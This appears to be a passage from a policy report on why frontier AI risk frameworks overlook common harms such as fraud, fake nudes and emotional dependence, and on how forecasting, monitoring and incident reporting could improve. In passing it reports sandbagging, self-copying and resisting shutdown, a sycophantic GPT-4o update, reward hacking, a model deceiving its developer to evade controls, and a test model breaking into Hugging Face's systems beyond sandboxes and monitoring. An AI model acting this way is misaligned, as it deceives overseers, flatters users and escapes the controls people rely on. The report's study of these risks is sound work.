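The Code brought manipulation back into OpenAI's published plans without producing a test for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with the Code and SB 53, covers harmful manipulation alongside weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It sets out three capability tiers for each of the other risks but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. When OpenAI (2026) published the document in May, it said the Preparedness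 Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

The choice of experts may also affect these lists, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the remit. OpenAI's testers for GPT-4 included specialists in education, healthcare and law, and the list of risks for that model included overreliance. For the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI draws on academics, independent specialists, industry bodies and the US government, and a group of its own leaders approves the threat models. A panel of social workers that applied the five criteria strictly would still have had to leave out emotional dependence.

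### Harms that a capability test can't show

In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished three levels of AI evaluation: what a model can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. They found that most existing evaluations covered only the first level.

OpenAI designs its capability tests to find the most an attacker could get out of a model, so it tests a version that rarely refuses and gives it the best available tools. This makes sense for biological weapons, since a single success could be disastrous. It is much less useful for scams in which criminals use a model to translate messages. The model translates equally well for a tourist and a scammer, so no score on a translation test could separate safe models from dangerous ones.

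Whether someone becomes emotionally dependent on a model varies with the user, the model and how long they talk. MIT and OpenAI studied this in a four-week trial, but a company that updates its models every few weeks may not want to wait for such a result. A capability test is faster and gives a clear score, which makes it tempting to concentrate on the harms it can detect.

Requiring risks to be measurable makes sense, because a company that promises to stop at a certain level of danger has to be able to tell when a model has reached it. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that some risks "resist easy quantification" and that it relies on expert judgement for them.

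But common harms aren't missing only because they are hard to measure. OpenAI's framework has a second list, "Research Categories", for risks that don't yet meet its criteria. One is sandbagging, in which a model performs differently in a safety test than in real use. Another is a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown. Both are hard to measure, but OpenAI still lists them because they could contribute to severe harm. It could study emotional dependence in the same way if the framework's definition of severity allowed it.

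### What the MIT study asked experts

In the MIT FutureTech study mentioned earlier, experts judged the severity of a much wider range of risks, 24 in all. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 people from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. Of those surveyed, 214 completed all three rounds.

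On the experts' scale, "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. These five risks had the highest average severity if organisations and governments took no additional measures against AI risks:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Estimated chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
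| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first of these five harms from the last, so their order means little. They also aren't ranked by how common they will be, although a common harm could still score highly if experts added up the damage to all its victims.

The scale made it awkward to add up a harm's cost over several years. In a pilot, a financial loss counted as catastrophic above $10 billion, but some AI risks already seemed to cost more than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the next level down, "severe", ending at $10 billion. A harm that cost $10 billion a year would total $50 billion after five years, which falls in neither level. The scale's ten areas of damage also did not include psychological harm.

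That omission may partly explain the results for overreliance. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* defines this risk to include emotional dependence. It ranked 20th of 24 in severity but eighth when all the experts chose the three risks that most concerned them. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts may have had concerns the scale did not fully capture, or that risks outside their own field stood out more to them. The study put fraud and sexual imagery in a single category, so it can't show which the experts considered worse.

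Who could take part also mattered here. Participants needed either at least two years in a relevant job, such as at an AI laboratory, safety organisation or policy institute, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some risk managers from banks took part, but a detective who investigates romance scams or a social worker like those Freed and colleagues interviewed would probably not have qualified.

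The experts also rated severity only in fields they knew, so the number of people judging each risk ranged from 34 to 163. If weapons specialists are generally more pessimistic than specialists in overreliance, weapons will rank higher even if the two risks are equally severe. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years.

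### Do other teams cover the rest?

Developers can reasonably defend leaving common harms out of their frameworks. OpenAI says its wider safety work addresses many less severe harms, and that it set a high bar for its framework so that the worst risks would get attention "commensurate with their magnitude". A company that put every harm on one list might spend all its time on everyday user complaints. Severe and common harms also need different methods, because OpenAI can find and ban a gang of scammers after its first victims, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it is released.

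Much of this other work does happen. OpenAI's transparency report describes filters for child sexual abuse material, tests for bias, and rules against impersonating candidates. OpenAI's investigators found the Date Bait scam and, 18 months after the company removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework, the network of invented Iranian journalists. OpenAI's *Safety* news page lists new protections for teenagers from October 2026. Legislators have also filled some gaps. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request, and a California law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

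This division of labour doesn't always ensure that common harms outside the main framework are properly tested before release. OpenAI released a sycophantic version of GPT-4o without properly testing it for sycophancy. Ten days earlier, it had published the revised Preparedness Framework, in which it said it was studying its models' effects on emotional well-being. The framework applies to updates that might reach a new level of dangerous capability, which a more flattering chatbot normally wouldn't do.

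The Grok case shows a similar gap at xAI, which had banned pornographic images of real people but released photo editing without safeguards to enforce the ban. Neither case shows how often such failures happen, because harms that product teams prevent rarely make the news.

The two kinds of policy also differ in who can hold the company to them. For its tracked risks, OpenAI publishes thresholds, requires a report on safeguards once a model crosses one, and gives a board committee oversight of the decision, so outsiders can compare what it did with what it promised. According to its transparency report, tests for other harms can also delay a release, but the company doesn't specify there what result would do so. Usage policies mostly restrict users rather than commit the developer to withholding a product.

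A company can misjudge even the few severe risks it concentrates on. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI tracked only three categories of risk in its safety framework, including cybersecurity, and had warned there about models that could bypass sandboxes and monitoring. In August the company said it was rewriting the framework.

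The people who test a chatbot for flattery are mostly not the ones who test it for hacking. Giving the flattery testers the power to delay a release would cost money and take time, but it need not take attention away from cyberattacks. The breach is therefore not necessarily a reason to keep the list short, although OpenAI had trouble with even three categories.

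## How could frontier AI risk assessments forecast common harms better?

Developers could forecast common harms better by estimating a harm's frequency separately from its severity, starting from records of existing abuse, and checking their estimates after release. Forecasters in other fields have tested some of these methods, but hardly anyone has tried them on AI misuse, so the evidence for them is still mostly indirect.

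### Rank the harms twice

A developer can rank the same harms twice, once by prevalence and once by expected harm. The two rankings can differ widely. In the FBI's figures for 2025, phishing and spoofing drew nearly eight times as many complaints as business email compromise, but victims of business email compromise lost 14 times as much money. Ranking by prevalence would help the developer decide how many moderators to hire and what to count after release, while ranking by expected harm would help it decide whether to release the model at all. If there is only one list, common but mild harms end up below the catastrophes, and a busy team may never get to them.

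The order of a prevalence list depends on its categories. Fraud may rank first as a single category but drop out of the top ten if the team splits it into romance scams, fake invoices and a dozen other kinds. Adopting the categories that police forces or victim surveys already use would reduce this problem and make the list easier to check later.

An extra list also helps only if somebody has to act on it. OpenAI named emotional reliance as a risk more than a year before adding it to its standard safety tests.

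### Start from an existing crime

To forecast fraud, a developer can begin with the number of frauds that already happen, then estimate how many offenders will use the new model and how much it will help them. In this invented example, a country has 100,000 cases of a certain fraud each year. The developer expects 30% of the offenders to adopt its tool, and expects the tool to make their attempts 20% more successful:

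100,000 × 0.30 × 0.20 = 6,000 extra cases a year

The marginal risk is therefore 6,000 cases, on top of the 100,000 that would have happened anyway. The calculation assumes that the adopters were committing 30% of the frauds and that they make no more attempts than before. The assumption about attempts is doubtful, because AI often makes each attempt cheaper. If the adopters also make twice as many attempts, their 30,000 cases become:

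30,000 × 2 × 1.2 = 72,000 cases, or 42,000 extra

That is seven times the original estimate, and a test of how persuasive the model's messages are would have missed most of it. Writing out the calculation shows the developer which number most needs better evidence and how uncertain the result is. If adoption could be between 10% and 50%, and the improvement in success between 5% and 40%, the original formula gives 500 to 20,000 extra cases.

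There is some evidence that training people to use base rates improves their forecasts. From 2011 to 2015, a US intelligence agency funded a tournament in forecasting world politics. Psychologists gave randomly chosen forecasters less than an hour of training, which included how to look for comparable past cases. The trained forecasters were 6% to 11% more accurate than the others, depending on the year. The training also covered other techniques, so base rates may account for only part of the improvement.

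Researchers have already made this kind of estimate for a catastrophe. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses capability test results to estimate how many people a year would die in epidemics started by lone attackers. Six subject specialists and five superforecasters reviewed the work and gave their own low, middle and high estimates. The same approach should be easier for fraud, because it can start from hundreds of thousands of recorded cases.

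Recorded cases are only a fraction of the real total, however, and that fraction can change when a bank or police force makes reporting easier. By 2026, any count of fraud also includes fraud committed with AI, so a developer that starts from the latest figure is estimating how much fraud its new model will add beyond what older models already contribute. That may be very little even if AI as a whole has added a great deal.

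### Ask people who see the abuse

A machine-learning engineer has little basis for estimating what share of fraudsters will adopt a tool. Fraud investigators, content moderators, bank staff and victims know more about how offenders work. A developer could ask each of them, separately and in writing, what kinds of cases they have seen in the past year, what slowed the offenders down, and what the offenders would do without that obstacle. Collecting the answers before any meeting would keep the discussion from centering on the first vivid story someone tells.

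The evidence for doing this is indirect. Freed and colleagues learned about 27 types of attack by talking to abused women and the professionals who help them. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors caught the rest. The incidents were mostly service failures, but engineers can set up monitors only for problems they have thought of. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) note in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* that red teaming is good at finding rare, high-impact flaws but may similarly miss broader classes of risk.

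Each of these practitioners sees an unrepresentative selection of cases. A detective hears from victims who went to the police, often after large losses, and a moderator sees what users or software have flagged. Knowing a subject well also doesn't make someone good at estimating numbers, as the virologists showed when they tried to predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. It may be best to have practitioners describe how the abuse works and people with a record of accurate forecasts estimate how common it will be.

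The developer then has to act on the answers. OpenAI did not do this when some expert testers had doubts about an update to GPT-4o that flattered users.

### Record the forecasts and score them

The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, measures how far a probability was from what happened. The outcome counts as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't, and the score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Suppose that one analyst gives a 10% chance that a harm will become common, another gives 60%, and the harm does become common:

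(0.10 − 1)² = 0.81

(0.60 − 1)² = 0.16

Lower scores are better, so the 60% forecast did much better. If the harm had not become common, the 10% forecast would have scored 0.01 and the 60% forecast 0.36. Answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25, so a forecaster who can't average below that over many questions adds nothing useful.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores by exaggerating. If an analyst really believes that the chance is 30% but announces a probability p, the analyst's expected score is:

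0.3(1 − p)² + 0.7p²

This comes to 0.21 if p is 30%, and 0.25 if p is either 10% or 50%. Honesty gives the best expected result.

At the start of 2026, a developer could have recorded the probability that the FBI would count more than 30,000 AI-related complaints that year, up from 22,364 in 2025. The developer could then check that forecast against the bureau's next annual report. A few dozen such forecasts each year would show whether the developer's risk team predicts better than someone who assumes last year's figures will repeat.

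Scoring forecasts is much less useful for rare catastrophes. If one expert puts the chance of an epidemic in a given year at 0.3% and another at 1.5%, and no epidemic happens, their scores are 0.000009 and 0.000225. With differences this small, it would take a very long time to tell who was right.

A company may also have legal reasons not to write such numbers down. If it forecasts 6,000 extra frauds and releases the model anyway, a victim's lawyer could use the forecast against it in court. If the company deposited sealed forecasts with an outside body, it at least couldn't rewrite them later, though a court could probably still demand to see them. Companies could also choose easy questions to forecast so that they score well, so someone else should choose at least some of the questions.

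### Two expert panels, two opposite errors

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists in a written test on troubleshooting experiments.

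Most of the participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. Working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, the institute found that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey and at least five years earlier than most participants had forecast. A second capability, answering long questions about biological threats, had probably also arrived early.

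The panel also forecast the effect of safeguards. The median expert's estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also took measures against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to check their customers and orders.

In the institute's later study, on Active Site's trial, Parry and colleagues found the opposite mistake. Forecasters greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed with help from language models. They also overestimated how many would succeed without models, with a median forecast of 12% when the actual rate was 6.6%. A developer that had learned from the earlier survey to expect everything sooner than experts predict would have forecast the trial even less accurately. The experts had underestimated how quickly models would improve on written tests and overestimated how much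 this would help beginners in a laboratory.

The biosecurity experts were less accurate than the superforecasters but more accurate than the virologists. The groups kept this order in more than 75% of resamples of the answers, which is suggestive but far from conclusive.

A quarter of the forecasters put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. Their forecasts moved much closer together after they learned the trial's result and saw one another's forecasts, but that doesn't show the forecasts were accurate.

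The two studies are also hard to reconcile. The experts in the earlier survey put the risk at 1.5% once AI matched the virologists, which it then did. Yet the forecasters in the later study gave a median of 0.3%, even though their definition of an outbreak also included those that did $1 trillion in damage. They were a different group and may have been less worried. Or people may raise their estimates more when asked to imagine a dangerous capability than when it actually arrives.

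There seems to be no comparable study of fraud, sexual deepfakes or emotional dependence. Such a study would be easier to check, because new figures on fraud come out every year.

### Watch how people use the model

No forecast made before release will be right about everything, so developers also need to notice their mistakes early. One way is to give a new model to a small group and expand access in stages, as OpenAI did in 2022 with its image generator DALL-E 2. But the early users may differ from later ones, and the trial has to be large enough to detect rare harms. If none of 10,000 users suffers a certain harm, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000. Among ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users in late 2025, that rate would have meant 240,000 people harmed.

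A modest trial can detect problems that are more common. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week. At that rate, about 15 of 10,000 trial users would have such conversations each week, but evaluators would have to look for them.

After release, a company can study conversations in bulk without staff reading each one. Anthropic described a tool for this, Clio, in December 2024 and used it to analyse that year's elections. Claude summarises each conversation, leaving out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Clio discards groups that contain too few people, and analysts see only the rest. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose topics Anthropic already knew, Clio recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

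Clio can reveal abuse that nobody had listed. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts writing spam to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts' requests were suspiciously alike. A similar method might pick out a scam gang from its translations and staff reports, even though each one looks like ordinary office work.

Discarding small groups protects users' privacy, but it also hides rare abuse. Clio covers only conversations with Claude, and it can't measure consequences. For example, Anthropic may learn that many people ask for help with love letters, but not how many of the recipients lost money.

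Developers' threat reports partly fill this gap, because investigators follow individual cases beyond the chat. For example, OpenAI's account of the Date Bait gang explains how the scam worked, which totals can't show. But these reports mostly describe cases that investigators found interesting, so they are a poor guide to frequency. They would be much more useful for forecasting if companies also published how many accounts they banned for each kind of abuse, using the same categories every time, along with the number of active users and investigators. Without those figures, readers can't tell whether a rise in reported scams could just mean that the company had hired more people to look for them.

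### Which harms must companies report?

Reports to the authorities could supply some of the counts that news databases lack, but the new legal duties cover only serious events. Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
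- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Sidhu and colleagues give the deadlines as two days for disrupted infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for the rest.

California's SB 53 is narrower. It covers catastrophes, and deaths or injuries that result from losing control of a model or from someone stealing or tampering with its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this makes a catastrophe materially more likely and happens outside a test designed to provoke such deception. Developers must report an incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, defines incidents the same way and allows 72 hours to report them.

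The table applies these definitions to some harms that have become common. The answers for the EU follow the wording of the Act, which regulators may interpret differently.

| Harm | Reportable in the EU? | Reportable in California or New York? |
|---|---|---|
| A scam that costs one person $40,000 | Probably not, unless it counts as serious harm to property | No |
| A fake nude of a private individual | Possibly, as a breach of fundamental rights | No |
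| Emotional dependence on a chatbot | Only if it seriously harms the person's health | No |
| A suicide to which a chatbot contributed | Yes | No |
| Invented cases in a court filing | Probably not | No |

The laws therefore will not produce good statistics on most common harms. They also do little to collect reports of near misses, events that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Sidhu and colleagues note that established high-risk industries routinely collect these reports, but AI has no widely used system for this. SB 53's clause on deceptive models is an exception because it requires developers to report cases of deception even if nobody gets hurt.

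A regulator could ask companies for yearly counts of confirmed scams and sexual images. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, partly because harms that look minor one at a time can be severe in total. A yearly count would take much less work than a separate report on every scam, which would overwhelm companies and regulators. California has adopted this approach for companion chatbots, whose operators must report from July 2027 how many times they referred users to crisis services in the previous year.

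Counts alone won't show whether a safeguard worked, and existing incident records help little. Popchanovska and colleagues used a language model to classify the responses to AI incidents described in thousands of news articles. They caution that a reported response may be only a promise, and that their data don't show whether any response reduced harm. A forecaster who needs the probability of a harm with and without a safeguard still needs experiments to measure the difference.

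### Assessors inside the companies

Developers control most of this information, so outsiders can rarely check a forecast against it. In late 2026 two developers began giving some outsiders access. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argued for such access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It pointed out that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Such late testing could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in a model's development.

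According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company in October began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. Six METR employees use Anthropic's internal tools, but Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

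Anthropic soon used that power on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the evidence could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose this and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, but readers still have to take much of its reasoning on trust.

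OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announces arrangements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. In the pilot described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six people will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating.

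Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of chief executive Sam Altman's September promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. By early December, Apollo had said that OpenAI had narrowed the project. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo might therefore be unable to tell whether the models can act against users.

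None of these projects is mainly about common harms, although Transluce's work on manipulation may touch on some of them. With similar access to abuse reports, banned accounts and the results of small trials, assessors could compare a company's forecasts of common harms with what happened and publish the scores. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would mostly not apply, since a competitor couldn't use the number of romance scams on a service to build a better model. The company might still want to hide an embarrassing number, so it would need to agree in advance to publication.

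### Why forecasting will still fail sometimes

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its effects are hard to foresee. By the time the effects are clear, so many people depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. For example, making email senders prove their identity would have meant changing a few dozen sites in 1973, but mail systems all over the world by the time phishing was common. Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to solve the problem, and recommended choices that would be easy to reverse.

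A company that runs a model on its own computers can reverse some mistakes quickly. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering update within four days. But people can quickly become attached to a model. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users protested so strongly that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Developers can't recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so they have more reason to study likely abuse before release.

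Base rates can also fail badly when something new is spreading. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, gives the early weeks of COVID-19 as an example in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described a split between people who extrapolated the growth in infections and people who noted that very bad outcomes are historically rare. Within weeks the second group proved disastrously wrong. The AI Futures Project concedes that critics could choose examples of scares that came to nothing, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910. A base rate also failed for spending on AI-made political adverts. Someone who used the 2024 total to predict the 2026 one would have been wrong by a factor of more than 3,000.

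One precaution is to make two forecasts, one that assumes a steady rate and one that assumes growth. Suppose a new kind of fraud produces 1,000 cases in its first three months. At a steady rate, there would be 4,000 cases in the year. If cases doubled every three months, there would be 15,000. The second quarter's count would be about 1,000 under the first forecast and about 2,000 under the second, so a company that keeps quarterly counts can find out after six months which is closer.

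Work on common harms could also take staff away from preventing catastrophes. In the example near the beginning, the expected harm of a catastrophe with a 0.1% annual probability was ten times that of a common petty harm. Cutting the catastrophe's probability by a tenth would be worth as much as eliminating the petty harm. If the probability were 0.01%, cutting it by a tenth would be worth only a tenth as much. A company should therefore compare what an extra month of work on each would achieve, which also depends on how hard each problem is. Counting scams and adding a few dozen forecasts takes little work, and the people who do it would mostly not be virologists or experts on misaligned AI.

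### Resilience

Some researchers think society should depend less on predicting harms and more on being able to withstand them. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they doubt that controlling the models will be enough.

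Kapoor and Narayanan make the argument at greater length in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they define resilience as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. When worms spread across the early internet, software companies improved their programs, fixed flaws faster and paid people to report new ones, while governments did not restrict access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any unaided person have been free for years, and defenders have benefited greatly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. In biology, screening orders for synthetic DNA helps whether or not the buyer used AI.

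The same approach can work for fraud. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims up to £85,000 when criminals trick them into making a bank transfer within the UK. This limits victims' losses and gives banks a reason to stop suspicious payments, and it doesn't depend on predicting how many scammers will use chatbots.

Kapoor and Narayanan were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI is unlike earlier technologies because its dangers can surprise even its developers. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including stopping companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that such restrictions would help for a few months at most, until open models caught up, and that a society that relied on them would be badly exposed when they failed. They admit that the US government's record on resilience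 is poor, and that early internet attacks did serious damage before defences improved. They expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk from AI-assisted attacks.

In a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the AI Futures Project doubts that having capable AI in many hands makes society more resilient. It asks whether a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks or with thousands of cryptocurrencies. It also argues that giving defenders better AI won't help if that AI is misaligned. These are serious objections to relying on resilience against the most extreme risks, but they have little bearing on whether banks should reimburse victims of romance scams.

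The two sides also disagree about whether forecasts of AI catastrophe deserve any weight. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that there are no similar past events from which to estimate the probability, so estimates are personal judgements that differ wildly. The 200-fold range among Parry's forecasters supports their argument. The AI Futures Project replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war, which Narayanan and Kapoor treat as a legitimate concern, and that being very uncertain about a danger is no reason to ignore it. Fraud has plenty of past cases to estimate from, so neither argument is a reason to avoid forecasting it.

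Resilience is less effective against harms that nobody can undo. A bank can return stolen money, but removing a fake nude from a website doesn't make classmates forget it, and no fund can compensate people who died in an epidemic. Prevention matters more for these harms, so forecasting them does too.

Resilience also costs money, so someone has to decide which protections to fund. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. A water company with a limited budget might have to choose between keeping manual controls in case its AI system fails and training staff to recognise a cloned voice on the phone. To choose sensibly, it needs at least a rough forecast of how often each problem will occur and how much damage it will do.
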